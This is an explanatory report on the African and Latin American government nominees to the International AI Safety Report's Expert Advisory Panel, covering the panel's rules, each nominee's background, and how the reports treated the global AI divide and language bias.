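# African and Latin American nominees to the International AI Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel

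## How the panel was set up and what its members can do

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review of what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they carry and how people might manage those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and appoints the group that writes it. An interim report came out in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. Governments nominate almost all of the panel's members, and six of those governments are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) or Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). Rules from February 2024 set out what their nominees can do to the text, and give them rather less power than the publicity around the report suggests.

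*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defined general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. This includes the language models behind chatbots but not a program that only plays chess. "Global South" loosely refers to the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, though people usually include Chile, which the World Bank classes as high-income.

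The AI divide is the unequal distribution between countries of AI development and of AI use and its benefits. Bengio defined the AI R&D divide as a disparity in research and development between regions, and traced it to differences in computing power, talent, money and infrastructure. The unequal distribution of use and benefits is the adoption divide. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the February edition that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country can close the adoption divide without closing the R&D divide, for example if most of its people use a foreign chatbot every day but nobody there could afford to train one.

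### How countries got their seats

The project began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the governments there agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It focused on "frontier" AI, chiefly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and committed its signatories to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. On the second day, they backed a "State of the Science" report, and the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it. In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government promised him an advisory panel with members from "countries attending the Summit and other partner countries".

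According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants pointed out that developing countries may lack the technology to design and build AI but will still feel the effects of its use. This is the R&D divide, though the summary does not use that term.

Few of them were at the summit, though. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, expected about 100 attendees because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). A researcher writing for LSE Blogs concluded that representation had never been a goal. The researcher also objected that the summit's themes, misuse and loss of control, had little to do with the problems some countries already faced. One example was Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago de Chile where residents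 were fighting a planned Google data centre. The complaint was about the summit, but the panel drew its members from the countries invited to it.

That list had 30 countries, including the UK, so the six African and Latin American countries held a fifth of the country seats. Of Africa's 54 UN member states, 51 had no seat, including South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia. Most Latin American countries also had none, including Argentina, Colombia and Peru. The European Union and the United Nations each had a nominee from the start, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had one by January 2025. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the panel list, so the African and Latin American share was six of 29.

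The six countries joined by different routes. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the confirmed guests in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* list of 31 October, the day before the opening. Chile was not on that list but is among the countries named in the Declaration. Mexico is on neither, and first appears in the country list attached to the statement of 2 November. Officials have at different times described the entitlement as belonging to nations "present" at Bletchley Park, nations "invited" there, or attendees plus partners. Mexico fits the last two descriptions better than the first.

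None of this seems to have mattered much afterwards. Under the panel's rules, its membership should be re-evaluated after each summit. The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. All six countries kept their seats, although Rwanda is the only one of them among the governments in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* participants list.

Each invited government chose its own nominee. The rules set no qualifications for the role, and the six countries nominated both professors and ministers' advisers.

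### The February 2024 rules

The UK government published the panel's rules, 33 numbered paragraphs of principles and procedures, on 1 February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the Chair and the panel agreed the principles between them, so the nominees had some say in their own terms.

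As Chair, Bengio holds most of the power. Paragraphs 16 and 17 give him "ultimate responsibility" for the report and the final decision on its scope, who joins the writing group, and its content, including the final wording. The panel advises on these decisions. Bengio, rather than any government, also appoints a separate group of senior advisers, who are researchers that guide the writers.

The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared. The Chair presides, and members give feedback on drafts at these meetings. The Secretariat acts as the link between the members and the writers. It convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) hosts this administrative team, with help from staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

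When members disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat first work towards consensus. If the members still disagree after their meetings, the Chair decides. The Secretariat then circulates a near-final version, and any member who still holds a differing view can have it noted in a footnote or appendix of the report.

These paragraphs do not provide for a vote, require the Chair to give reasons for rejecting a comment, or require anyone to publish the comments or the writers' replies. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the press release that unveiled the panel, names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) among the inspirations for the principles. However, the AI report adopted neither the IPCC's line-by-line government approval of the summary for policymakers nor its practice of publishing reviewers' comments with the authors'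 responses.

There is a decent argument for not giving nominees a veto. The UK government could describe the January 2025 report as free of government influence over its content only because no government could block a sentence. If Rwanda's nominee had held a veto, the American and Chinese nominees would have held one too, and theirs would probably have shaped the text more. But without a veto, nominees have nothing to bargain with and can influence the report only by persuasion.

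The rules covered only the interim report and the first full one, and the drafters wanted them reviewed before any further edition, but they seem to have stayed in use. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still presented them as the panel's working rules after an update in July 2025, when the second full edition was in preparation.

### An imagined objection, from draft to print

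Suppose a nominee from one of the six countries reads in a draft that general-purpose AI systems now make far fewer factual errors than a year ago. All the tests behind this claim are in English. The nominee wants to add the words "in English" to the sentence and include a new subsection on how the systems perform in languages that developers rarely test.

The best time to propose a subsection on minority languages has probably passed, because adding one is a question of scope. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked the panel for comments that first helped to shape the interim report's scope and later addressed the full draft. A nominee who raised minority languages in that first round would have done so before the writing began. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues had outside specialists read the early drafts, and the panel reviewed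 a consolidated draft, as did the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Proposing a new subsection at that stage means asking the writers to reopen a structure they have already settled, and Bengio can refuse.

The two extra words are more likely to be accepted, and the nominee can cite paragraph 10 in support, which asks that reports acknowledge the limitations of the evidence they use. The nominee sends the comment to the Secretariat, which combines it with comments from some thirty other members. The comment could get lost at this stage without anyone intending it. A page of reasoning about Swahili or Yoruba may reach the writers as "add caveat on languages", and they could easily put the caveat in the wrong place or cut it for length.

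The writers then decide what to do with the feedback. Bengio and colleagues describe the team as using it "where appropriate", which tells a nominee very little. A careful writer would probably ask for a source, because the report only summarises existing research and paragraph 9 calls for high-quality sources only. If nobody has run the tests in Yoruba, the nominee has no study to offer, and the gap in research that prompted the objection now counts against it. The nominee's best reply is that "in English" accurately describes the tests and claims nothing about Yoruba. That should be enough to justify the two words, but not the subsection, which needs findings. Objections from countries that researchers rarely study seem more likely to fail at this stage than at any other, even if everyone involved is sympathetic.

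If the writers decline, the nominee can raise the matter at a panel meeting. Support from other members, such as those from Brazil and Indonesia, would help because the Chair and the Secretariat are supposed to look for consensus. But the panel does not vote, and Bengio makes the decision.

The nominee's last chance to respond is at the near-final version, when they can ask for a printed note. The rules give the Chair no discretion to refuse one. But the note leaves the sentence about errors unchanged, and a minister who reads only the executive summary may never see it. The nominee must also be willing to have it printed under a name that readers will connect with a government. In May 2024, only Ireland's nominee asked for a note.

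All this makes influence hard to measure from outside. If the writers had added "in English" at the first request, no reader could have traced the words to the nominee, whereas the failed objection would appear with the nominee's name and country.

### Technical feedback, and promotion at home

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Readers can therefore take the names on the list as those of people who gave technical feedback. Paragraph 11 of the 2024 principles had already ruled out policy recommendations. In the imagined case, pointing out that the tests are all in English is technical feedback, but asking rich countries to pay for tests in African languages is a policy proposal, which the writers could not adopt however good the case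 for it.

The wording also protects the nominees and their governments. A seat on the panel does not commit Kenya or Brazil to anything in the text, and according to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its advisers or of the governments that supported it.

Publicity for the report has described the panel's role less carefully. Bengio said in a UK government press release of February 2024 that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". The UK government's page for the interim report credited the panel with overseeing the work. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair, described the new edition as "backed by" the panel. Under the rules, members do not write, oversee or approve the report. "Backed by" is especially hard to reconcile with the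 report's own phrase, "technical feedback only". Where the descriptions conflict, the rules and the report's front matter are the better guide, since they set out a procedure and the others are meant to attract readers.

Members have one more task once the text is final. The UK government wrote in its July 2025 notice listing the members, *International AI Safety Report*, that the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The 2024 principles contain no such duty, and the notice does not explain how members should carry it out. For the six countries, this could matter as much as commenting on drafts, because a ministry with no AI safety staff may well learn about the risks from the country's nominee. The task also puts the nominee in the imagined case in an odd position, presenting to colleagues at home a report in which the sentence about factual errors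 still does not mention that the tests were in English.

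## The people nominated by the six countries

Seven people have held the six African and Latin American seats on the panel. Brazil and Chile nominated university computer scientists, Kenya and Nigeria nominated people from their ministries, and Rwanda nominated the head of a technology policy centre. Mexico nominated an economist and former diplomat whom the official list describes as a company director. None of the seven seems to be known mainly for research on the dangers of advanced AI. This is slightly awkward because the panel's job is to give technical feedback, but several of them know things about governments and poorer economies that an AI safety researcher probably would not.

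### Who held each seat

In February 2024 the UK government announced that "32 prominent international figures" would begin work as the panel. It named three of them, none from the six countries. The panel had 32 seats at the time, but Kenya's was vacant, so the government had probably counted seats rather than people.

Mary Kerema held the seat as Kenya's interim member by the time of the interim report in May 2024. The UK government's author list for the January 2025 report has Nusu Mwamanzi instead. Kerema was back by July 2025 and kept the seat for the February 2026 edition. The lists include no reason for either change. If Mwamanzi joined partway through the first full report, the discussion of its scope may already have been over. Kerema could also have returned too late to discuss the scope of the next edition, though she already knew the process.

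The other five countries have kept the same nominee since the interim report. This is normal for the panel. Between the January 2025 author list and the UK government's list of July 2025, only five of the 30 countries changed their nominee or lost one: Australia, Kenya, the Philippines, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Staying on should help, because by the third edition a nominee who had been there throughout could compare two rounds of comments with how the writers responded, which nobody outside the process can do.

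The July 2025 list gives these posts:

| Country | Nominee | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho | Professor, University of São Paulo |
| Chile | Raquel Pezoa Rivera | Academic, Federico Santa María Technical University |
| Kenya | Mary Kerema | Deputy Director ICT at the communications ministry |
| Mexico | José Ramón López Portillo | Managing Director, LobsterTel |
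| Nigeria | Olubunmi Ajala | Technical adviser to the communications minister |
| Rwanda | Crystal Rugege | Managing Director, Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |

These titles are not reliable on their own. The same list gives Ajala's job, word for word, to South Korea's nominee, which must be a copying mistake. Kerema's title looks out of date, and Ajala's and López Portillo's leave out much of their work.

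### Computer scientists from Brazil and Chile

Carvalho works at the university's Institute of Mathematical and Computer Sciences in São Carlos. He was its director in May 2024, according to Agência FAPESP's *World experts create document on AI capabilities and risks* (2024), an article from the news service of São Paulo's public research funder, and he still held the post in March 2025. He coordinates the Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence Recreating Environments and is a principal researcher at a centre that applies mathematics to industry. He belongs to TC 12, the AI committee of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). In IFIP TC 12's *The International AI Safety Report* (2025), the committee welcomed his part in the work.

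Carvalho's seat still came through the government. According to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025), which his institute's press office wrote for the university newspaper, Brazil's science ministry invited him because of his expertise. The ministry also helps to fund his AI centre, but he probably doesn't just repeat the government's views. In the same article, he criticised the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan of 2024 for supporting infrastructure much more than research and training, which he sees as the main reasons for advances in AI. A professor might be expected to make this criticism, since universities would receive much of the money he wants moved.

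The official lists contain much less about Pezoa. *Informe internacional sobre la seguridad de la IA* (Bengio, 2025), the Spanish executive summary of the January 2025 report, gives only her university, and the UK's list adds only the word "Academic". She was still at the university in October 2025. Neither list mentions a government post. They also don't describe her research, so it is hard to tell which parts of the report she was best equipped to check.

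### Officials from Kenya and Nigeria, and Rwanda's policy centre

Ajala, a data scientist and economist, has two government jobs. He advises Nigeria's communications minister on AI, research and data, and he is national director of the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), part of the government's National Information Technology Development Agency. ICEGOV's conference biography, *Olubunmi Ajala*, gives both jobs, but the UK's list includes only one.

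NCAIR's *About us* lists research areas including robotics, finance, agriculture and drones. It lists "security AI" but not AI safety. It also lists natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. This could matter for the panel, because a centre like NCAIR could perhaps run the missing tests in languages such as Yoruba.

Ajala's public statements on AI are mostly about opportunity. Aiyegbusi and Ajala (2024), in *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators*, announced a 100 million naira fund that NCAIR had launched with Google for Nigerian AI start-ups. The chosen companies would also get mentoring, contacts abroad and access to Google's AI tools and infrastructure. Folarin Aiyegbusi, Ajala's co-author, heads Google's work with start-ups in sub-Saharan Africa.

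The post came out in September 2024, between the interim report and the first full one, so Ajala was advising on a review of general-purpose AI while running a programme with one of its largest developers. There is no sign that this affected his comments, and the programme may have helped start-ups that could not otherwise afford such tools. But the overlap shows that a nominee's independence from companies is worth examining, as well as independence from government.

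A year later, in Vanguard's *Nigeria on track in emerging tech development* (2025), he called the country's progress in emerging technologies "evolving but full of promise". A call for start-ups and a chat at a technology conference are not obvious places to discuss catastrophic risk, so these sources don't show that he is unconcerned about it.

Kerema has spent her career in government computing. She oversaw the development and maintenance of large public systems, including one for managing the country's schools, according to Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Mary N. Kerema, OGW*. She was then deputy director for e-government at the ICT Authority, a state body, before the ministry made her Secretary for ICT, E-Government and Digital Economy. Kenya National Commission for UNESCO's *Ms. Mary N.Kerema* also lists her as Secretary. The UK's July 2025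 list gives her title as "Deputy Director ICT", which is closer to her earlier job. Neither Kenyan profile is dated, so she may have been promoted after the list came out, but Secretary is the better guide to her present post.

Kerema's ministry led Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. According to OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), the strategy aims to make the country a regional leader in AI research, innovation and application, with priorities that include data, infrastructure, talent, governance and equity. A Secretary for ICT would normally be involved in such a strategy, but it is unclear what Kerema contributed, and the strategy does not show her own opinions about AI risk.

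Mwamanzi held Kenya's seat when the first full report came out, but a search found nothing about Mwamanzi's post or career. Any account of what a Kenyan official brought to the panel therefore has to rely on Kerema.

Rugege is harder to classify than Ajala or Kerema. The World Economic Forum's *C4IR Rwanda* describes Rugege's organisation, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, as a collaboration between Rwanda's ICT ministry, which hosts it, and the Forum, the foundation behind the Davos meetings. The two signed the agreement in January 2020 and launched the centre in March 2022. The centre helps to design, test and refine policy frameworks for new technologies, so Rugege is something between an official and a policy researcher.

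Earlier in her career, she developed business intelligence software at IBM and then helped to set up and expand Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Africa, according to the Africa Soft Power Project's *Crystal Rugege*. She also sits on the board of I&M Bank Rwanda and on the advisory board of Andela, a company that matches software developers with employers.

At the launch, she described the centre as playing "a critical role in responsibly accelerating technological adoption" (World Economic Forum, *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network*, 2022). Her emphasis was much the same in October 2024, when she recorded a podcast with Landry Signé of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The podcast's summary presents Africa's growing young population as a possible digital workforce for the world, and gives the centre's aims as responsible adoption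 and international cooperation on AI talent (Rugege and Signé, *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa*, 2024).

Most of this concerns the adoption divide, though the part about talent also concerns the R&D divide. "Responsibly" leaves room for caution, but a slogan about doing both does not settle how much adoption Rugege would give up to avoid a given risk.

### Mexico's economist

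López Portillo is managing director of LobsterTel, but his biography from the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, is mostly about his academic, government and UN work. He trained as an economist and took a doctorate in political science at Oxford, where he co-founded and coordinated a centre for Mexican studies. He was an undersecretary in the Mexican government, Mexico's permanent representative to the UN organisations in Rome, and independent chairman of the council of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. He also represents Mexican industrial confederations in the UK and the Nordic countries.

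In 2021 the UN Secretary-General reappointed him to a group of ten experts who advise on using technology for the UN's development goals. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP co-chair Cherry Murray appointed to the UN TFM 10-member group* (2021) listed him as science diplomacy adviser to the Mexican government and chairman of two companies, Zenith Energy and Q-Element. He therefore has closer ties to the state than the label "businessman" suggests.

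He has also argued at length about what automation will do to poorer countries, in his book *La Gran Transición* and in an interview about it with a Peruvian website (de Althaus and Bustamante, *Entrevista a José Ramón López Portillo*). The interview is undated but seems to predate the panel. He argues that machines take over tasks before whole jobs. They start with the repetitive, predictable parts of an accountant's work, for example, and then move on to the rest. If the present kind of economy continues, he expects them to replace every human activity eventually, whether in 20 years or 100.

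For Mexico or Peru, he thinks the trouble starts long before that. "Estamos siendo irrelevantes" ("We are becoming irrelevant"), he says. Such countries tried to move up in world trade by adding value through manufacturing, and they relied largely on cheap labour. Once robots do the work, cheap labour matters less and factories can return to rich countries. He cites a Nike plant in Germany where 160 people would make half a million shoes, work that had employed thousands elsewhere.

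A universal basic income would not obviously help these countries, because someone has to pay for it. A rich state could tax its own productive companies, but López Portillo asks whether American companies would also pay the income of Peruvians and Mexicans, and he seems to doubt it. He would rather the state direct money and effort towards innovation. By his figures, Mexico spent about 0.55% of its national income on research and development and Brazil 1.1%, compared with a world level of 1.6% or 1.7%. He also worries about governments that use AI to watch their citizens, especially those that offer no welfare or security in return.

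His economic argument is much closer to the AI divide than to the dangers of the most advanced models. Parts of it are open to dispute. Factories do not move only for wages, for instance, and he concedes that experts' forecasts of job losses vary wildly. He says he wrote the book in Spanish because so little research existed on Spanish-speaking countries or on developing countries in general, a problem that any nominee from the region would face on the panel.

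### Expertise and distance from government

Only Brazil, Chile, China and India have nominees who appear in the July 2025 list as professors or academics. Only Mexico and Japan nominated someone from a commercial company, and Japan's nominee was the chief technology officer of Sony. Most of the other countries nominated officials, scientific advisers or the heads of public research bodies, so Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda chose much as richer countries did.

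The professors have the clearest advantage in the technical part of the work. A machine learning researcher can check whether a test supports a claim in the draft, and can point the writers to a paper if it does not. Carvalho is well qualified to do this, and Pezoa presumably is too.

Among the officials, Kerema would have a good idea of what goes wrong when a ministry installs a new computer system in thousands of schools, and Ajala and Rugege have seen what local companies and regulators lack. But the report's writers could not use much of this knowledge, because it would reach them as policy advice or unpublished experience.

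López Portillo's most useful skill on the panel may have been diplomacy. He has chaired a UN council, so working towards consensus should suit him.

The two academics are the most independent of the nominees. Their universities employ them, so they could annoy a minister without necessarily risking their jobs. López Portillo has his own business interests but was advising his government until at least 2021. A ministry hosts Rugege's centre, and Ajala and Kerema work for ministries. Independence matters most when a nominee wants to publish a dissent under their own name. Readers would probably take a footnote from Kerema as Kenya's official position and see one from Carvalho more as a professor's opinion, which gives Kerema a reason to clear hers with colleagues first or leave it out.

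None of this is evidence that a government told its nominee what to say. Closeness to government is also useful, because Ajala can raise a finding directly with a minister, which Pezoa probably cannot do.

### Speaking about the report at home

Carvalho appears to have spoken about the report in more detail than the other nominees. In the *Jornal da USP* article, published five weeks after the January 2025 edition, he described how the panel worked. The experts reviewed drafts regularly, and each "had to suggest adjustments, additions, and changes". Later, a group of senior experts checked technical accuracy and a group of editors took charge of the final wording. By his account, the panel expected its members to comment, whereas the published rules seem to present commenting as an opportunity. He did not give an example of a change he had asked for.

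He also argued that countries like Brazil belong in the discussion. Jornal da USP quotes him comparing AI to a virus, because if one country fails to take precautions, the threat can spread from there to everyone else. He concluded that safety needs a coordinated global policy. The comparison works better for some risks than for others. A criminal could misuse a downloadable model from almost anywhere, so the least prepared country matters. But precautions in Brazil would do little about dangers that come from how a company trains its most powerful model, because few countries have such companies.

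For Brazil itself, he was more worried about skills. He wants AI training in every field of study, not only technical ones, and warned of a "new professional chasm" between people who can use AI and people who cannot. He expects job losses to hit harder in countries with weaker schools. He favours flexible regulation because AI moves quickly enough to make any law obsolete.

In the earlier Agência FAPESP article, Carvalho addressed the more dramatic risks, saying that nobody can yet predict the consequences of misuse or of AI more intelligent than humans, and that this made it urgent for experts to write documents like the panel's. The article appeared in the same month as the interim report but linked instead to the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, so it publicised the subject and his role rather than any findings.

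Pezoa presented the January 2025 report at a forum in Valparaíso on 29 October 2025, according to Inria Chile (2025), the Chilean branch of a French computing institute, which co-organised the forum. She showed how quickly AI had gone from generating text to solving hard problems in mathematics and software engineering. She then described the report's three groups of risks: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and the environment. She said the report was meant to give objective information to society and "above all" to decision-makers and regulators, so that laws take the risks into account.

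Her listeners were mainly lecturers and students of engineering and computer science, rather than the regulators she had in mind. They were a sensible audience for a computer scientist, and her ideas may reach government in time as students take jobs there. The organiser's account does not mention that she sat on the panel, so readers would not learn from it that Chile had any part in the report.

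The publisher's description of *Tres crísis* (López-Portillo Romano, 2025), a history of Mexico's economic transformations, lists the panel among López Portillo's credentials. According to the description, AI is one of the pressures that have brought Mexico to an "extreme" turning point, and the country needs a stronger strategic role for the state and a new social contract. His seat on the panel lends the book some authority, but the book presents his own argument about Mexico and does little to spread the report's findings.

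It is unclear whether Kerema, Ajala and Rugege have presented the report in their home countries. Under the UK's July 2025 notice, they are expected to do so just as the professors are, but officials would most naturally do it in a memo or a meeting with their minister, which outsiders would rarely hear about.

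## The AI divide in the 2024 and January 2025 reports

The nominees who have spoken publicly about AI mostly talk about skills, jobs and access, so the AI divide is a natural place to look for their influence on the text. The 2024 interim report had a short, broad section on it, and the January 2025 report had a longer one that was mainly about who develops AI. Nobody outside the process can trace either section to a nominee, and the best evidence suggests that a member of the writing group was the source.

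### The argument in May 2024

"Global AI divide", section 4.3.2 of the interim report, argues that a few Western countries and China do most of the world's AI research and development. It predicts that general-purpose AI will widen the gap because it costs so much to build, with much of the money going to computing power. The leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, sold for about $15,000 at the time, and developers need thousands to build a leading model. Running a finished model is also expensive. One estimate put OpenAI's bill for answering users' queries at $700,000 a day in April 2023, or about $255 million a year.

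The argument also concerned talent, data and infrastructure. The United States had the largest share of elite AI researchers and attracted more talent from abroad than any other country. Poorer regions struggled to pay for collecting, labelling and storing data, and had fewer people who could use the data to build a model. Many also had poor broadband and frequent power cuts.

Companies outsource one stage of AI development to poorer countries. This "ghost work" includes labelling images, moderating content and rating a model's answers. The pay is low, and workers may face graphic material and erratic hours. The writers worried that these countries would supply labour for AI while richer ones took most of the benefits, and that systems used worldwide would reflect the values of large Western companies.

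The argument is plausible, but many of the section's figures measure the gap between companies and universities rather than between countries. Industry produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and universities produced three. About 70% of people with AI doctorates from North American universities went into industry, up from 21% two decades earlier. This gap is a problem for professors in Toronto as well as Nairobi. The section did include some geographical evidence. American institutions produced 54% of large language and multimodal models in 2022, and Africa appeared in the count of significant models only as the source of "at least one".

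### A longer section in January 2025

In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio said he wanted the next edition to discuss the divide in more detail, describing it as something that "prevents people around the world enjoying any benefits of AI equally". He did not mention who had suggested the topic. He also promised more on AI's environmental impact.

The full report, which the UK government published in January 2025, expanded both sections as promised. The environmental section grew from about one page to eleven. The section on the divide, now 2.3.2 and called "Global AI R&D divide", grew from under two pages to four, or from roughly 900 words to 1,500.

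The most useful addition explains how researchers in low- and middle-income countries depend on richer ones. They usually cannot afford to train a large language model, so they adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Developers in richer countries build most of these models with little training data in non-Western languages, so the models may handle tonal differences or non-Latin scripts badly. Copyright and privacy restrictions can also limit the researchers' work. They often need a foreign partner to get computing power or to publish in a leading venue, and ambitious students may have to move abroad, which leaves the next group of researchers with even fewer colleagues.

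The interim report had called the divide "multicausal" and linked it only in part to computing power. The January 2025 report also made a stronger claim about the cause, calling the rising cost of development "the main reason" for the divide. It had good evidence that costs were high and rising. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of two to three each year for eight years, and could pass $1 billion by 2027. An H100 chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, so 10,000 of them would cost at least $200 million.

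It is less clear that cost is the main obstacle for poorer countries. The report's clearest example of unequal computing power was still the gap between large companies and university labs. The report also acknowledged that nobody knew whether new infrastructure in a poorer country would attract talent or go unused for lack of experts, which could happen even if the infrastructure were free.

The section names two of the six nominees' countries, Kenya and Nigeria. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that included a data centre campus, but according to the section, such investments were unlikely to do much to close the divide. It gives Nigeria as an example of a country where basic electricity and internet networks would cost billions of dollars. It also reports progress in India, where the concentration of skilled AI workers had risen by 263% since 2016.

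The interim section did not discuss what might work, and the January 2025 one at least explained why so little is known. Technology companies were paying for digital skills training across Africa, Latin America and Asia, but there was no evidence that it led to significant new models. The full size of the divide was also unknown, because the usual measures count papers in top English-language journals and conferences. They miss good papers in Portuguese or Spanish, and visa rules and fees keep some researchers out of the English-language venues. The section's opening claim that attempts to close the divide "have not been successful" seems too strong, since the evidence was mostly missing.

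Later figures suggest that AI development is still very unequal. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reported that China held 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, which leaves about 16% for everyone else, including Europe and Japan. Patents are only a rough measure of research, though, and China's lead doesn't mean it builds most of the best models.

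### What the new title left out

Bengio's note was about people enjoying the benefits of AI, but the section that followed was about countries developing it. Adding "R&D" to the title excluded the adoption divide from the section's main subject. The report discussed adoption in its section on jobs instead.

The interim report had included an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The January 2025 report explained more fully why this could favour rich countries. Their workers do more of the tasks that AI can help with, and they have the infrastructure to adopt it sooner. Investors may then move money to those countries. Companies may also automate customer service at home instead of paying for it abroad, which would close off one way poorer countries have developed. The report acknowledged that AI could also help skilled workers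 in poorer countries compete for remote jobs, so the overall effect was uncertain.

López Portillo, Mexico's nominee, makes a similar argument about factories, but the resemblance is weak evidence that he influenced this passage. The writers cited published research for it, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for his work on automation, had joined the senior advisers since the interim report.

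The figures on adoption came largely from the United States. They showed that 1.4% of American construction and agriculture businesses reported using AI, but not how many Rwandans did. The writers acknowledged that international data were limited. Data did exist on some basic constraints, such as internet access, without which most people cannot use a chatbot at any price. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures showing that 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 67% worldwide.

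The report's scope also limited what it could say about unequal benefits. Both editions state that they do not aim to assess AI's benefits comprehensively, and the 2025 edition calls these benefits "vast" but "beyond this report's scope". This is reasonable for a safety review, which would be much longer if it also had to estimate gains in medicine and farming. But it makes the report less useful to governments that mainly fear missing out, because they need to know what they would miss. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope again.

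### Languages and under-represented groups

Both editions treated missing languages and cultures mainly as a kind of bias. The interim report explained that developers train general-purpose AI mostly on English-language and Western material. Digitised books and websites leave out oral traditions, for example, so a model may learn very little about communities that rely on them. The report concluded that AI was much less safe and reliable in some societies than in others. It also treated new datasets for six African sign languages as a modest step.

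The bias section grew from two pages to eight in January 2025 and showed more clearly where bias enters. For instance, the people who label data may not understand a joke from another culture, and MMLU, a widely used test of models' knowledge, is centred on the United States. A good score on MMLU is therefore poor evidence that a model can answer questions about Nigerian law. The imagined nominee raised a similar objection about tests in English.

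Evidence about Africa and Latin America was still thin. The report's most vivid example was a model for expectant mothers in rural Malawi that would fail if its data came from mothers in urban Canada, an illustration for which it cited no trial. The newest studies it described were about dialects of English, including African American English, and gender bias in Hindi. It also noted that there was little research on bias based on tribe or caste.

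Three weeks after the report came out, researchers from these regions discussed their concerns about AI safety in a Brookings webinar, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies raised the absence of Creole and Indigenous languages, reliance on foreign systems and threats to call-centre jobs. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, speaking about Africa, added shortages of computing power and electricity, and worried that AI companies could decide alone which parts of their models to share. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Latin America had no clear definition of AI safety, and that Spanish perhaps had no perfect translation of the term.

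The January report covered most of these problems, at least briefly, but gave less space to Chege's point about who controls access. This suggests that the report roughly reflected the concerns of researchers from the regions. But the webinar is not an independent check, because its moderator, Chinasa Okolo, was in the report's writing group.

### Who shaped the text

Okolo has the clearest link to this material. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024), she wrote that she had contributed to the interim report's analysis of under-represented languages and cultures, and of bias. Her summary of the AI divide lists the same four barriers as section 4.3.2, in the same order: digital skills, computing power, infrastructure and economic dependence on richer countries. She probably wrote at least part of that section, though she does not explicitly say so. She was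 still in the writing group in January 2025.

Similarly, Sayash Kapoor, another writer of the 2025 edition, led a section on open models that drew on a 2023 workshop, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. This kind of evidence favours writers, because they can claim credit for a section more easily than a nominee can for a comment that changed a few sentences.

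Even a passage that clearly drew on Nigerian, Brazilian or Chilean experience might have come from one of Bengio's senior advisers rather than a nominee. His advisers on both editions included Olubayo Adekanmbi, formerly of Data Science Nigeria, Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile.

The best evidence for the panel's influence is Bengio's account. In his foreword to the interim report, he credited the panel with "initially shaping the report's scope" and wrote that its members' perspectives had "broadened and strengthened" the text. His account deserves some weight because he had the final say on the text. But he was thanking the whole panel, and nobody published the individual comments, so his account doesn't show whether the African and Latin American nominees influenced the report.

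In his January 2025 foreword, he thanked the panel together with the writers and senior advisers but did not repeat the point about scope. He credited outside reviewers from industry and civil society with making the report more comprehensive. The panel may have done less the second time, or he may simply have worded his thanks differently.

Okolo did not seem to think the panel had settled the question of inclusion. In September 2024, while the full report was being prepared, she called for a concerted effort to include governments, researchers and civil society advocates from the Global South. Okolo and Raji later criticised the wider practice of asking Global South countries to sign agreements that others have already drafted.

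### One country's printed objections

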